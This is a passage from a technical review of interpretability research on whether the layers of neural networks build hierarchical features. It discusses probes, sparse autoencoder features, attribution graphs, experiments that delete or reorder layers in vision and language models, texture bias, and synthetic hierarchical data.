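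Other recent results disagree on which concepts come first. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that truthfulness was most readable in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, and toxicity and sentiment only in later layers. Scores for reasoning fell below their starting value between layers 6 and 14, then recovered at layer 15. If simple concepts came first, we would expect sentiment to come before truthfulness, because sentiment often depends on single words like "awful".

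### From words to meaning and back

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) compares representations of whole sentences in DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, rather than probing for one concept at a time. About 2,000 of the sentence pairs had the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "He wrote a long letter yesterday" and "I met a famous person once". Other pairs were paraphrases.

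For each layer, the researchers tested whether sentences with similar vectors had partners that were also similar to one another. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Syntax pairs scored above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers kept the tokens in order. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and lower again in the last.

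Most parts of speech can be identified from individual words, so the steady score for syntax does not necessarily mean that the model analyses grammar in its first layers. Paraphrases, however, differ in words and word order, so the rise in their score shows that the vectors depend less on wording in the central layers than in the early ones.

To check that they were measuring meaning, Acevedo and his co-authors averaged the vectors for a sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed the direction of this average, T, from the vector X of the English sentence:

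X − (X · T / |T|²) T

A sentence's paraphrase ranked among the top three candidates 85% of the time before the removal and 66% afterwards. The accuracy of a probe for the sequence of parts of speech stayed at 85%. Removing an average over sentences with the same syntax instead cut that probe's accuracy to 10%, without making paraphrases harder to find.

Acevedo and colleagues found that syntax and meaning separated less cleanly in the similarity scores, because removing syntax also made paraphrases less similar. This would be consistent with a model that builds meaning from syntax, but they removed syntax and meaning from the same layer and did not trace how one leads to the other. They also used sentences of at most ten words and did not test how the removals affect the text the model generates.

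The drop at the end makes sense because the model's task is to output a specific token. De Vries had proposed the same explanation for BERT, where the probe weights peaked in layers 5 to 9 and then declined. In DeepSeek-V3 the drop occurs only in the last layer, while Gemma 3 12B reaches its high scores for meaning earlier and then dips.

The logit lens tracks the turn towards output words by applying the output matrix to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. In Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting predictions began to resemble the final ones around the middle of the network. From about the same point, each layer changed the residual stream much less. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on predictions for later tokens, and concluded that this half mainly refines the choice of the current token.

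In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before reading out that layer's prediction. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens, such as "the", more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. By the final layer, around 80% of these early predictions had changed. Function words and punctuation were the first to be predicted correctly, followed by nouns and verbs.

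Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine", but the guess may come from the lens rather than the early layers. The lens is trained to match the final predictions, and if a layer contains no useful information, the best the lens can do is favour common words. Gupta and colleagues tested the lens and concluded that its predictions do reflect the early layers. Either way, these layers seem to contain little information about the specific next word.

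A second experiment did not use the lens. While Pythia answered a multiple-choice question, the researchers replaced its activation at one layer with an activation from a question about whether a text was positive or negative. When they replaced an early layer's activation, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. From around the middle layer onwards, it answered "positive" or "negative". So by then the activation determines what kind of answer the model will give, and the later layers determine which option it gives.

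### Sparse features and the random-network test

Because of superposition, researchers usually study language models through the features of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many to inspect by hand, so a language model describes each one from the texts that activate it most. The model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

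In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models and to copies with random weights. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in smaller models. When they instead gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell close to chance.

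A random network can do well because it still produces a consistent pattern for each token. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe, whether or not training contributed to it. Similarly, Nie and colleagues obtained a crisp picture of a cat from an untrained image network. A high share of describable features in a layer is therefore not evidence of learned concepts, and a difference between layers is good evidence only if a random network of the same design doesn't show it.

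The trained and random models did differ in how features changed with depth. Heap and his co-authors used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, so features became less tied to particular tokens, while features in the random models did not become more complex with depth.

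High entropy alone does not make a feature abstract, because the features that responded to pure noise had high entropy too. But the trained models' later features had both high entropy and descriptions that still predicted when they were active, as one would expect of concepts that go beyond single words. This is compatible with a return to specific words in the last layers, because entropy here refers to the tokens in the input, and a feature that promotes "Austin" as the next word can be active after many different tokens.

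Most of this evidence comes from transformers. State space models such as Mamba read text in order and compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared the sparse features of a small Mamba model with those of Pythia, a small transformer, on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature with the largest overlap, defined as the number of tokens that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. The overlap was above 0.35, their threshold for strong alignment, for 99.98% of Mamba features.

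This label seems generous, since the highest overlap was 0.41. Two features active on 100 tokens each would reach that score if they shared 58. Nagaraj and colleagues set the threshold after seeing the scores, and acknowledge that they had no baseline for features that match by chance. The score also depends on how often features are active, so two unrelated features that are each active on 58% of tokens would also reach 0.41. They compared only one layer from the middle of each model, so the result can't show whether Mamba's features develop in the same order.

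### Following a two-step answer

Attribution graphs are an attempt to show how a language model computes one feature from others. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, describes the method.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. Each of its features takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
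2. Run a prompt through the original model and record its attention pattern, meaning how strongly each position draws on the others. Hold this pattern and the scaling factors in Norm fixed.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to the input of each later one. With attention and scaling fixed, this is the feature's activation times the total weight of the routes between them.
4. Add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, and leave out features that contribute little to the answer.

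Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the answer "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas, so the model had to supply that step itself.

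To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had merely accompanied the answer, replacing them would not have produced California's capital. Replacing features is also more informative than only silencing them, which often makes an answer worse without showing what the features contributed. The experiment is strong evidence that later features use an intermediate result, though here the model combines a chain of facts rather than the parts of an object.

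It is less clear how common such chains are. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The top token from the largest transcoder-based replacement model matched the original model's on only 50% of prompts, according to the summary in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*. Neuronpedia, an online platform for inspecting features, reports that other groups have reproduced many of the findings in open models, though some pieces were missing and the groups could not interpret some components.

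The original method holds attention fixed, so it cannot explain why the model moves information from one word to another. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an account of attention.

The transcoder can also change the apparent depth of a computation, which is a more direct problem for the layered account. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tested the method on a toy network with known wiring and found that the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same output. The usual penalty on active features favored this replacement, presumably because one-step circuits need no features for the intermediate steps. This error would hide composition rather than create it, so it casts little doubt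 on the Texas step, which the intervention confirmed.

The Dallas graph also had a route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* looked for this pattern, in which one feature affects another both directly and through a third, in 99 attribution graphs. It found the pattern more often than expected by chance in every graph. Residual connections make such shortcuts possible in the model itself, but a cross-layer transcoder could also introduce them, which makes direct connections harder to interpret.

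If models solve problems by building on intermediate results, questions with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and his co-authors tested this in Llama 3.1 with mathematical problems of increasing difficulty and factual questions with increasing numbers of steps. They calculated the average depth of the layers that mattered for later computation and found that it did not depend on difficulty or the number of steps. In an arithmetic example, all the numbers remained important until the middle of the network, with no sign that the later steps happened in later layers.

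Csordás and his co-authors conclude that the models were not composing intermediate results in these cases. The Dallas experiment shows that a model can do so, at least for one kind of question. Both results could hold if a two-step question needs so few layers that the first half of the network is enough. Csordás and his co-authors also describe their two-step factual example as less clear than the arithmetic. But their result counts against the idea that large language models routinely use extra layers to build longer chains.

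## Moving or removing layers, and cutting up the image

If each layer builds on the one before it, removing or reordering layers should ruin a network. If an image classifier recognises objects by how their parts fit together, rearranging the parts should ruin its accuracy. Researchers have tested both predictions, usually by changing whole layers or whole images instead of single units.

A network that survives such a test is more informative than one that fails it, because a network can fail even when the affected layer computes no new features. For example, if a layer only reorders its units, deleting it would ruin the network because the next layer's weights would multiply the wrong activations.

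### Transplanting layers

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze their weights, and trained new layers on top to classify B. As a control, they did the same with the first few layers of the B network. Any loss of accuracy in the control can't be due to the copied features being wrong for the task, because they were learned on B.

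The original B network classified 62.5% of images correctly. With one or two copied layers, both versions did equally well. With three to five, even the control did worse, especially when the cut came after layer 4 or 5. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and that the new upper layers could not relearn this adaptation alone. With six or seven copied layers, the control did almost as well as the original network, but the layers from A did clearly worse because their features were specific to A's classes.

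This specificity was greater when the two tasks differed more. The drop in accuracy by the last layers was 25% when A contained man-made things and B natural ones, compared with 8% for the random halves. Even features from the distant task worked better than random ones. Accuracy was close to chance with three or more layers of frozen random weights, though training sometimes failed to converge and might have worked with other settings.

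The last two results are about "higher" in the sense of closer to named categories, since the top layers were the most specialised for the classes in the training task. The adaptation between neighbouring layers is more relevant to composition. We would expect it if features in layer 5 combined particular features in layer 4, but any computation that training spreads over two layers could have the same effect. The drop in performance disappeared when the copied layers could keep learning, so it was a problem of training and not a permanent limit.

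### Deleting and shuffling residual blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from trained networks without retraining them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Their residual network had 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks, each with a residual connection around it. Deleting one block usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the resolution of the feature maps had a modest effect. A 200-layer network trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

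To explain this, Veit and colleagues write out the paths through the network. For an input x and three blocks f₁, f₂ and f₃, the output is

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)) + f₃(x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)))

With a way around each block, the signal has eight paths:

| Blocks on the path | Paths |
|---|---|
| none | x goes straight to the output |
| one | 1; 2; 3 |
| two | 1→2; 1→3; 2→3 |
| three | 1→2→3 |

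Deleting block 2 removes the four paths that include it and leaves the other four intact. VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

A simple case shows why the loss can be so small. Suppose a network has three residual blocks, and each multiplies its input by 0.1 and adds the result to that input. The output is then 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331 times the original input. The path that skips every block contributes 1, the three paths through one block contribute 0.3 in total, the three through two blocks contribute 0.03, and the path through all three contributes 0.001. Deleting a block lowers the output to 1.21 times the input, a change of 9%. Without residual connections, the output would be 0.001 times the input, and deleting a block would make it ten times as large. Real blocks are non-linear, so their output isn't an exact sum of separate path contributions, but the same reasoning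 roughly applies when each block makes a small change.

It also suggests why the order of the blocks might matter little. Swapping blocks 1 and 2 affects only the two paths that go through both. When Veit and colleagues swapped random pairs of blocks in the trained network, the error rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling instead of jumping to chance level. The error also rose gradually as they deleted more blocks. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves only one path in 1,024, but the network still classified about 80% of images correctly.

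In the full network, over 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. The gradient shrinks with every block it passes through, so the training signal comes mostly from shorter paths. Veit and colleagues calculated that most of it comes from paths 10 to 34 layers deep, which they call relatively shallow.

These paths are shallow only compared with 110 layers. Zeiler and Fergus's whole network had eight layers, so a path of ten layers could easily hold a hierarchy from edges to objects. The deletions do contradict the idea that each of the 54 blocks adds an indispensable level to the hierarchy. This bears only on "higher" in the sense of composition, and the later blocks may still be more invariant or closer to named categories.

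### Refining one estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, offer a different explanation. Residual networks for images consist of a few stages, each containing several blocks that work at the same resolution. On their account, the first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features and the remaining blocks improve it, so the features' level of complexity changes only between stages.

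If Aᵢ is the value that feature i is approaching and aᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is its value after block k, they require the average error over many inputs to be zero:

E[aᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − Aᵢ] = 0

For example, if the final value is 10 for each of two images, the first block might give 7 and 13, and the second 9 and 11. The average is 10 after both blocks, but the spread shrinks. Deleting the second block would give the next block a noisier version of the features it normally receives, rather than different features.

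Greff and colleagues tested this on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 images. The average error was close to zero in the first three stages, though not in the fourth, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block in every stage. The shrinking spread is weak evidence. Nobody knows the true value of a feature, and if the stage's last output is used instead, the outputs of later blocks will usually be closer to it because fewer changes remain.

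Their visual example is more informative. In the first block of one stage, three of the nine image patches that most activated a unit showed light sources and six showed shiny highlights. Two blocks later, eight of the nine showed highlights. The unit had become more selective by using more of the surrounding image, but it still detected the same kind of thing. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, which has no residual connections, also improved over several layers, so refinement is not unique to residual networks.

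The refinement account also fits the deletion results, because Veit and colleagues found that deleting the blocks between stages hurt performance most. Their shuffling experiment could swap only blocks of matching size, which in practice meant blocks from the same stage, so it could not test the order of the stages.

Greff and colleagues do not reject the hierarchy. They point out that a standard textbook already allows for computing a concept in many more steps than there are levels of concepts. A 50-layer network with four stages might have only four levels.

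### Rearranging the layers of a language model

Transformers also have residual connections, but they don't have stages with different resolutions, so any layer can take any other's place. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer made the model's next-token predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

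In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) removed single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Among the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one layer.

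From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages. Early layers join tokens into words and names, the next build features from the context, later ones turn these into candidate predictions, and the last suppress whatever would add noise to the prediction. They describe the evidence as tentative and the boundaries between stages as fuzzy. Like the account by Greff and colleagues, this would be a hierarchy with far fewer levels than the network has layers.

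Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They kept the first and last few layers in place and did one of the following to the layers in between:

- skipped them
- replaced them all with copies of the centre layer
- ran them in reverse or random order
- gave them all the same input and averaged their outputs
- fed this average back into the same group of layers several times

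Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre one did by far the most damage and quickly reduced the model to guessing, so the middle layers don't all do the same job. But running them in a random order did much less damage than skipping them, and even reversing them did less. If each layer needed the result of the one directly below it, reversing them should have been about as bad as skipping them.

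Running the layers side by side was also better than skipping them, and repeating this several times was better still. One explanation is that some layers can contribute only after receiving the output of others, which would be evidence of composition. The best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of layers in the group. A simpler explanation for this is that averaging 10 layers shrinks each one's contribution to a tenth, and about 10 repetitions restore its normal size, whether or not the layers depend on each other.

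Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, tests separately whether one layer can replace another and whether two layers can trade places, measuring how far each change moves the model's predictions. In every model tested, trading places did no more damage than replacement. In two Pythia models, the gap between the two effects grew during training. Training therefore made the layers more different from one another without making their order matter to the same degree. Such layers add different things to the residual stream but mostly don't need each other's results.

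The gap also varies between models. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing a middle layer with its neighbour changed little. In Qwen3-8B, a much larger and newer model, replacement was far more disruptive. When Garcia deleted layers from Qwen3-8B, choosing them with the trading-places test did several times less damage than choosing them with the replacement test.

Layers can even be copied between models. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) used two versions of Qwen3-8B, one trained to reason in English and the other in French. The English version reasoned better, and copying its layers 13 to 22 into the French version passed on some of that advantage, while the model still wrote its reasoning in French. This fits the idea that the outer layers handle language and the middle ones more general content. Unlike Yosinski's two networks, both versions came from the same original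 model, which probably explains why the copied layers fitted so well.

### Multi-step tasks suffer more

Much of the evidence for robustness comes from predicting the next token of ordinary text or answering multiple-choice questions. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy fell fastest on GSM8K, which contains school maths word problems, and ARC, which contains science exam questions. When the middle layers ran side by side, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. Commonsense questions were less sensitive to the order of the layers.

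In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Removing certain layers sharply reduced performance on maths and programming but had little effect on summarising news articles. They also removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B and retrained it on answers from the original model. It regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write out an answer.

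Retraining the pruned models on maths problems recovered only part of their lost accuracy. On GSM8K, the pruned Llama model improved from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the original. The pruned Qwen model improved from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% for the original.

This is what we would expect if reasoning depends on chains of layers, but errors also accumulate in long answers. If a damaged model gets each token right 99% of the time and one mistake spoils the answer, it will complete a 200-token solution correctly only 13% of the time. To rule out this explanation, Shrestha and colleagues used problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still caused large drops. The damage therefore affects the arithmetic itself, but the cause could be the loss of a single layer that is important for arithmetic rather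 than a break in a chain of intermediate results.

Multiple-choice tests can also understate the damage to a model. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined questions that models had answered correctly both in their own words and from a list of options. With parts removed, the models often failed to produce the answer but could still pick it from the list. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that early layers mattered most when the test only compared the likelihood of given answers, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and for generating text.

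So the claim that most layers are dispensable holds for average text and for recognising answers, but much less for multi-step work. If "higher" means composed from simpler parts, the multi-step tasks are more relevant, because most tokens in ordinary text may not need a long chain of intermediate results.

### What models do with extra layers

Larger models usually have more layers. They could use these for longer chains of computation, or to do the same computation in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues found no link between a question's difficulty and the depth of the layers that mattered. They also compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and one with 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller one's. The best matches were at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of 28 corresponds roughly to layer 24 of 48.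 They conclude that the larger model stretches out the smaller one's computation. But the maps would show this pattern even if the larger model also had features that the smaller one lacks, since those would only add to the prediction error.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the point at which a model stops building features and starts refining its prediction. One of their measures is the layer from which updates mostly strengthen what is already in the residual stream instead of erasing it. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 28 layers, this was layer 17 for commonsense questions, 20 for school maths and 18 for competition maths, so harder problems did not consistently use more layers. Relative to the model's total number of layers, its position was similar in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and in models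 trained to write long chains of reasoning.

But the measures disagree. Another measure, based on when the logit lens comes close to the final prediction, put the turning point in the same 7-billion-parameter model at layer 25 for all three tasks. In one small model, it gave layer 1 for school maths and layers 20 and 24 for the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable.

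Curth, Lawrence and colleagues used a more controlled task in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). The model reads a short story about a family, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and must complete a sentence about how Elizabeth is related to Michael. The answer is always a single token, and each chain has two to ten relations.

In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story and then restored the original activation at one layer and one word, to see whether the original answer came back. This showed where the model was still using that word. When the chain was longer, models generally began to combine information from different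 words at earlier layers.

The effect was clearer after training on the task. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, the models solved longer chains in later layers and used more of their layers to combine relations. But they also lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. Models whose attention weights alone were retrained kept their language ability and handled these longer chains better, but the layer at which the answer appeared hardly depended on chain length. Csordás and colleagues had also found that models trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps. Transformers can therefore learn to use depth for composition, but the need to predict all kinds of text may usually prevent this.

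Two-step questions provide more direct evidence that layers work in order. *Turbo Connection* (2026) cites 2024 research in which language models resolved the first step in lower layers and the second in higher ones, as one would expect from the Dallas example.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, approached the question through the prediction error, or loss. They compare three possibilities: each layer adds a new level of abstraction, the layers take small steps along one smooth path, or many similar layers make independent estimates whose errors partly cancel. In the last case, averaging ℓ estimates reduces the variance of the error to σ²/ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should be

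L(ℓ) = c / ℓ

Using about 200 data points from the Chinchilla family of language models, Liu and colleagues estimated that the part of the loss that depends on depth falls as 1/ℓ to the power of 1.2 ± 0.3, where ℓ is the number of layers. In small artificial networks, averaging gave a power of about 1, meaning that doubling the number of layers would halve this part of the loss, while smooth steps gave about 3 once training was complete. In Pythia 410M, the middle layers also changed 99.6% of tokens by similar small amounts, with no sign that easy tokens were finished early. Deeper models made smaller changes per layer.

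These results are hard to reconcile with one level of abstraction per layer. However, they are averages over ordinary text, so rare chains of reasoning have little effect on them. Liu and colleagues also note that groups of similar layers could still perform different functions in sequence. In their example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" by using one group of layers to retrieve information about the Space Needle and a later group to extract the city. Adding layers would then enlarge the groups without adding steps to the sequence.

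A network may not need a fixed order of layers. Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Library of Layers (LoL)*, trained a language model that chooses the order of its layers for each problem. On sudoku puzzles and mazes, it used different orders for different solution strategies, and the researchers could make it use a particular strategy by controlling the order. The order of the layers therefore matters in this model, but no layer has a permanent place in a hierarchy.

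### Classifying an image from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, examined whether a classifier needs the arrangement of parts. Their BagNet, a ResNet-50 with its receptive fields restricted to small patches, adds up the evidence for each class from every patch and ignores where the patches are. It therefore cannot use the arrangement of parts over distances larger than a patch. If a car's wheels, windows and doors each fit into a patch, BagNet will score a heap of these parts about as highly as a car.

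BagNet's top five predictions included the right class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs when it used patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the area of the images these networks normally process. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it still matched AlexNet's accuracy.

ImageNet accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that a network has assembled whole objects from parts. The result is relevant to the stricter kind of composition, and also to "higher" in the sense of covering more of the input, since BagNet's last layers get close to named categories while covering very little of it. It does not rule out composition within a patch, where many layers can still combine edges into an eye or a piece of a wheel. It also does not prove that an ordinary ResNet works the same way, although Brendel and Bethge suspect that deep networks owe most of their advantage over older methods to better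 fine-tuning rather than a different strategy.

### The shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested ordinary networks on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. For the best-known image, a cat with an elephant's skin, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its three most likely answers was a cat. People mostly classified the images by shape.

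The usual score, called shape bias, is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a network chooses the shape for 20 images out of 100, the texture for 60 and something else for 20, its shape bias is 20/80 = 25%. The score leaves out the last 20 answers, so it measures preference rather than accuracy.

The network's answer changed with the texture even though the outline still belonged to a cat. This counts against "higher" in the sense of more invariant, if we regard texture as irrelevant to being a cat. It also counts against the idea that these networks recognise objects mainly by assembling their overall shape. But the same ResNet-50 learned to rely on shape when Geirhos and Michaelis trained it on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, so the network's design did not cause its reliance on texture. In ordinary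 photographs, texture is often enough to identify the class, so training on them does little to make a network rely on shape.

Later researchers questioned how well the images separate shape from texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that the texture often fills the background as well as the object, so the network gets much more information about texture than about shape. When the researchers painted the background white and then gradually restored it, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount restored.

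*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the supposed texture often contains colours, contours and pieces of the other object's outline. A picture with a "clock texture", for example, can include recognisable parts of clocks. The human participants chose their answers from a set of icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. The paper suppressed different kinds of information separately and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. That would fit both BagNet's success and the curve and wheel detectors in InceptionV1. The networks combine edges into parts, but may often recognise an object without using the overall arrangement of its parts.

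*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) cites 2021 research in which vision transformers were less biased towards texture than convolutional networks. It also notes that the original test covers only 16 familiar categories, whereas psychologists test children with shapes they have never seen. In its own comparison, trained networks matched objects by shape more often than untrained ones, so training on photographs makes networks use shape more, even if they still prefer texture.

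## Training on artificial data whose hierarchy is known

A researcher who finds a wheel detector in a network trained on photographs cannot check it against the true structure of the task, because nobody knows that structure or how many levels it has. The parts that people name are only one way to divide up a car, and BagNet's success suggests that a classifier may not need information about how those parts fit together. If the layers don't match the hierarchy the researcher expected, the network may not have built a hierarchy, or the researcher may have expected the wrong one.

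In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues trained networks on data they generated themselves. Their Random Hierarchy Model starts from a class label and applies a series of rules that turn it into a string of symbols. The network receives only the strings and labels, but the researchers know every intermediate feature and can test whether the layers recover it.

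### From a label to a string

The model has n_c classes and L levels of rules, and each level has a vocabulary of v features.

1. Pick a class. It has m rules, each of which replaces it with a different string of s high-level features. Choose one of these rules at random.
2. Replace each of the high-level features with s features from the level below, again choosing at random among m rules.
3. Continue until all L levels of rules have been used. The result is an input of d = s^L symbols.

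The m strings that can replace the same feature are synonyms. The researchers draw the rules at random once and keep them fixed for the whole dataset. No two features can produce the same string, so one can always work back from the input to the class.

Here is a small case with two classes, two levels, strings of two and two synonyms each:

| Class or feature | Can become |
|---|---|
| car | AB or CA |
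| boat | AC or BB |
| A | pq or rr |
| B | qp or pr |
| C | qq or rp |

To make a car, we could choose AB, then pq for A and qp for B, which gives "pqqp". If we replace pq with its level-1 synonym rr, we get "rrqp", which is still a car. If we instead replace AB with its level-2 synonym CA, we could get "rprr", a car that differs from the original in all four positions. But "pqqq" is a boat (AC), and it differs from the original in only one position. Inputs from different classes can therefore look more alike than inputs from the same class, as with the Samoyed and the wolf.

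This task needs the stricter kind of composition, in which the order of the parts matters. CA is a car and AC is a boat, so a network that only counted parts could not tell them apart.

### Which layers ignore which synonyms

A network that has learned the feature A should respond alike to pq and rr. To test this, Cagnetta and colleagues define the synonymic sensitivity of layer k to level l:

S(k, l) = ⟨‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(Pₗx)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(y)‖²⟩

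Here fₖ(x) is the list of activations in layer k for input x, Pₗx is x with every level-l string replaced by a random synonym, and y is an unrelated input. The angle brackets are averages. If exchanging synonyms changes the activations by an average squared distance of 2, and switching to an unrelated input changes them by 40, the sensitivity is 2/40 = 0.05. A sensitivity of 0 means that the exchange leaves the layer's activations unchanged, and 1 means that it changes them as much as switching to an unrelated input does.

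They measured this in convolutional networks with L + 1 layers, whose filters each cover s neighbouring positions without overlapping. With enough training examples, layer l + 1 and all later layers became invariant to exchanges of level-l synonyms. Layer 2 was invariant to exchanges at level 1, layer 3 to exchanges at levels 1 and 2, and so on.

The delay of one layer occurs because the network needs a non-linear step before it can give all synonyms of a feature the same value. A weighted sum of the input would have to meet v(m − 1) conditions with only v · s weights. With m = v = 8 and s = 2, that is 56 conditions for 16 weights, which is impossible in general.

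This is stronger evidence of composition than the invariance that Zeiler and Fergus measured in photographs. These networks have no residual connections, so once layer 2 no longer distinguishes pq from rr, the later layers have to use the feature A.

However, the filters line up exactly with the strings that the rules produce, so the network's design already contains part of the answer, unlike that of a network trained on photographs. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Those with more than L layers learned the task from a similar number of examples, so depth matters more for learning than the alignment does. But the layer-by-layer measurements come from the aligned networks.

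### How many examples the network needs

The network could learn that pq and rr are synonyms without being told, by counting how often each pair occurs with each class. In the small example above, an input that begins with qq or rp is always a car, one that begins with qp or pr is always a boat, and one that begins with pq or rr is equally likely to be either. Because synonyms have the same statistics, a learner could group them without knowing that A, B and C exist.

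The differences between the groups become smaller as the number of classes and levels grows, and chance variation in a limited training set can hide them. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate how much data the network needs by finding the training set size at which the chance variation is as large as the differences.

For a given class and position in the input, the rules offer a choice among m options at each of L levels, which makes m^L routes. These lead to m · v possible strings, so each string has m^L/(mv) routes on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by about the square root of this average. Relative to the average, the variation is

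signal ≈ √(mv / m^L)

In a training set of P examples, about P/(n_c · m · v) belong to the given class and have the given string in that position. This count also varies by about its square root, so

noise ≈ √(n_c · m · v / P)

The two are equal when

P = n_c · m^L

This version treats the routes as independent, but a fuller calculation gives the same result when m and n_c are large.

When L = 3, s = 2 and m = n_c = v = 8, a position has 512 routes and 64 possible strings, so a string has eight routes on average, give or take about 2.8, or 35%. In 8 × 8³ = 4,096 training examples, each combination of class and string appears about eight times, and this count also varies by about 35%. There are n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1)) = 8 × 8⁷ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so the network can learn the task from about one in every 4,096 of them. A fourth level would raise the number of training examples needed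 only to 32,768, but it would square the number of possible inputs.

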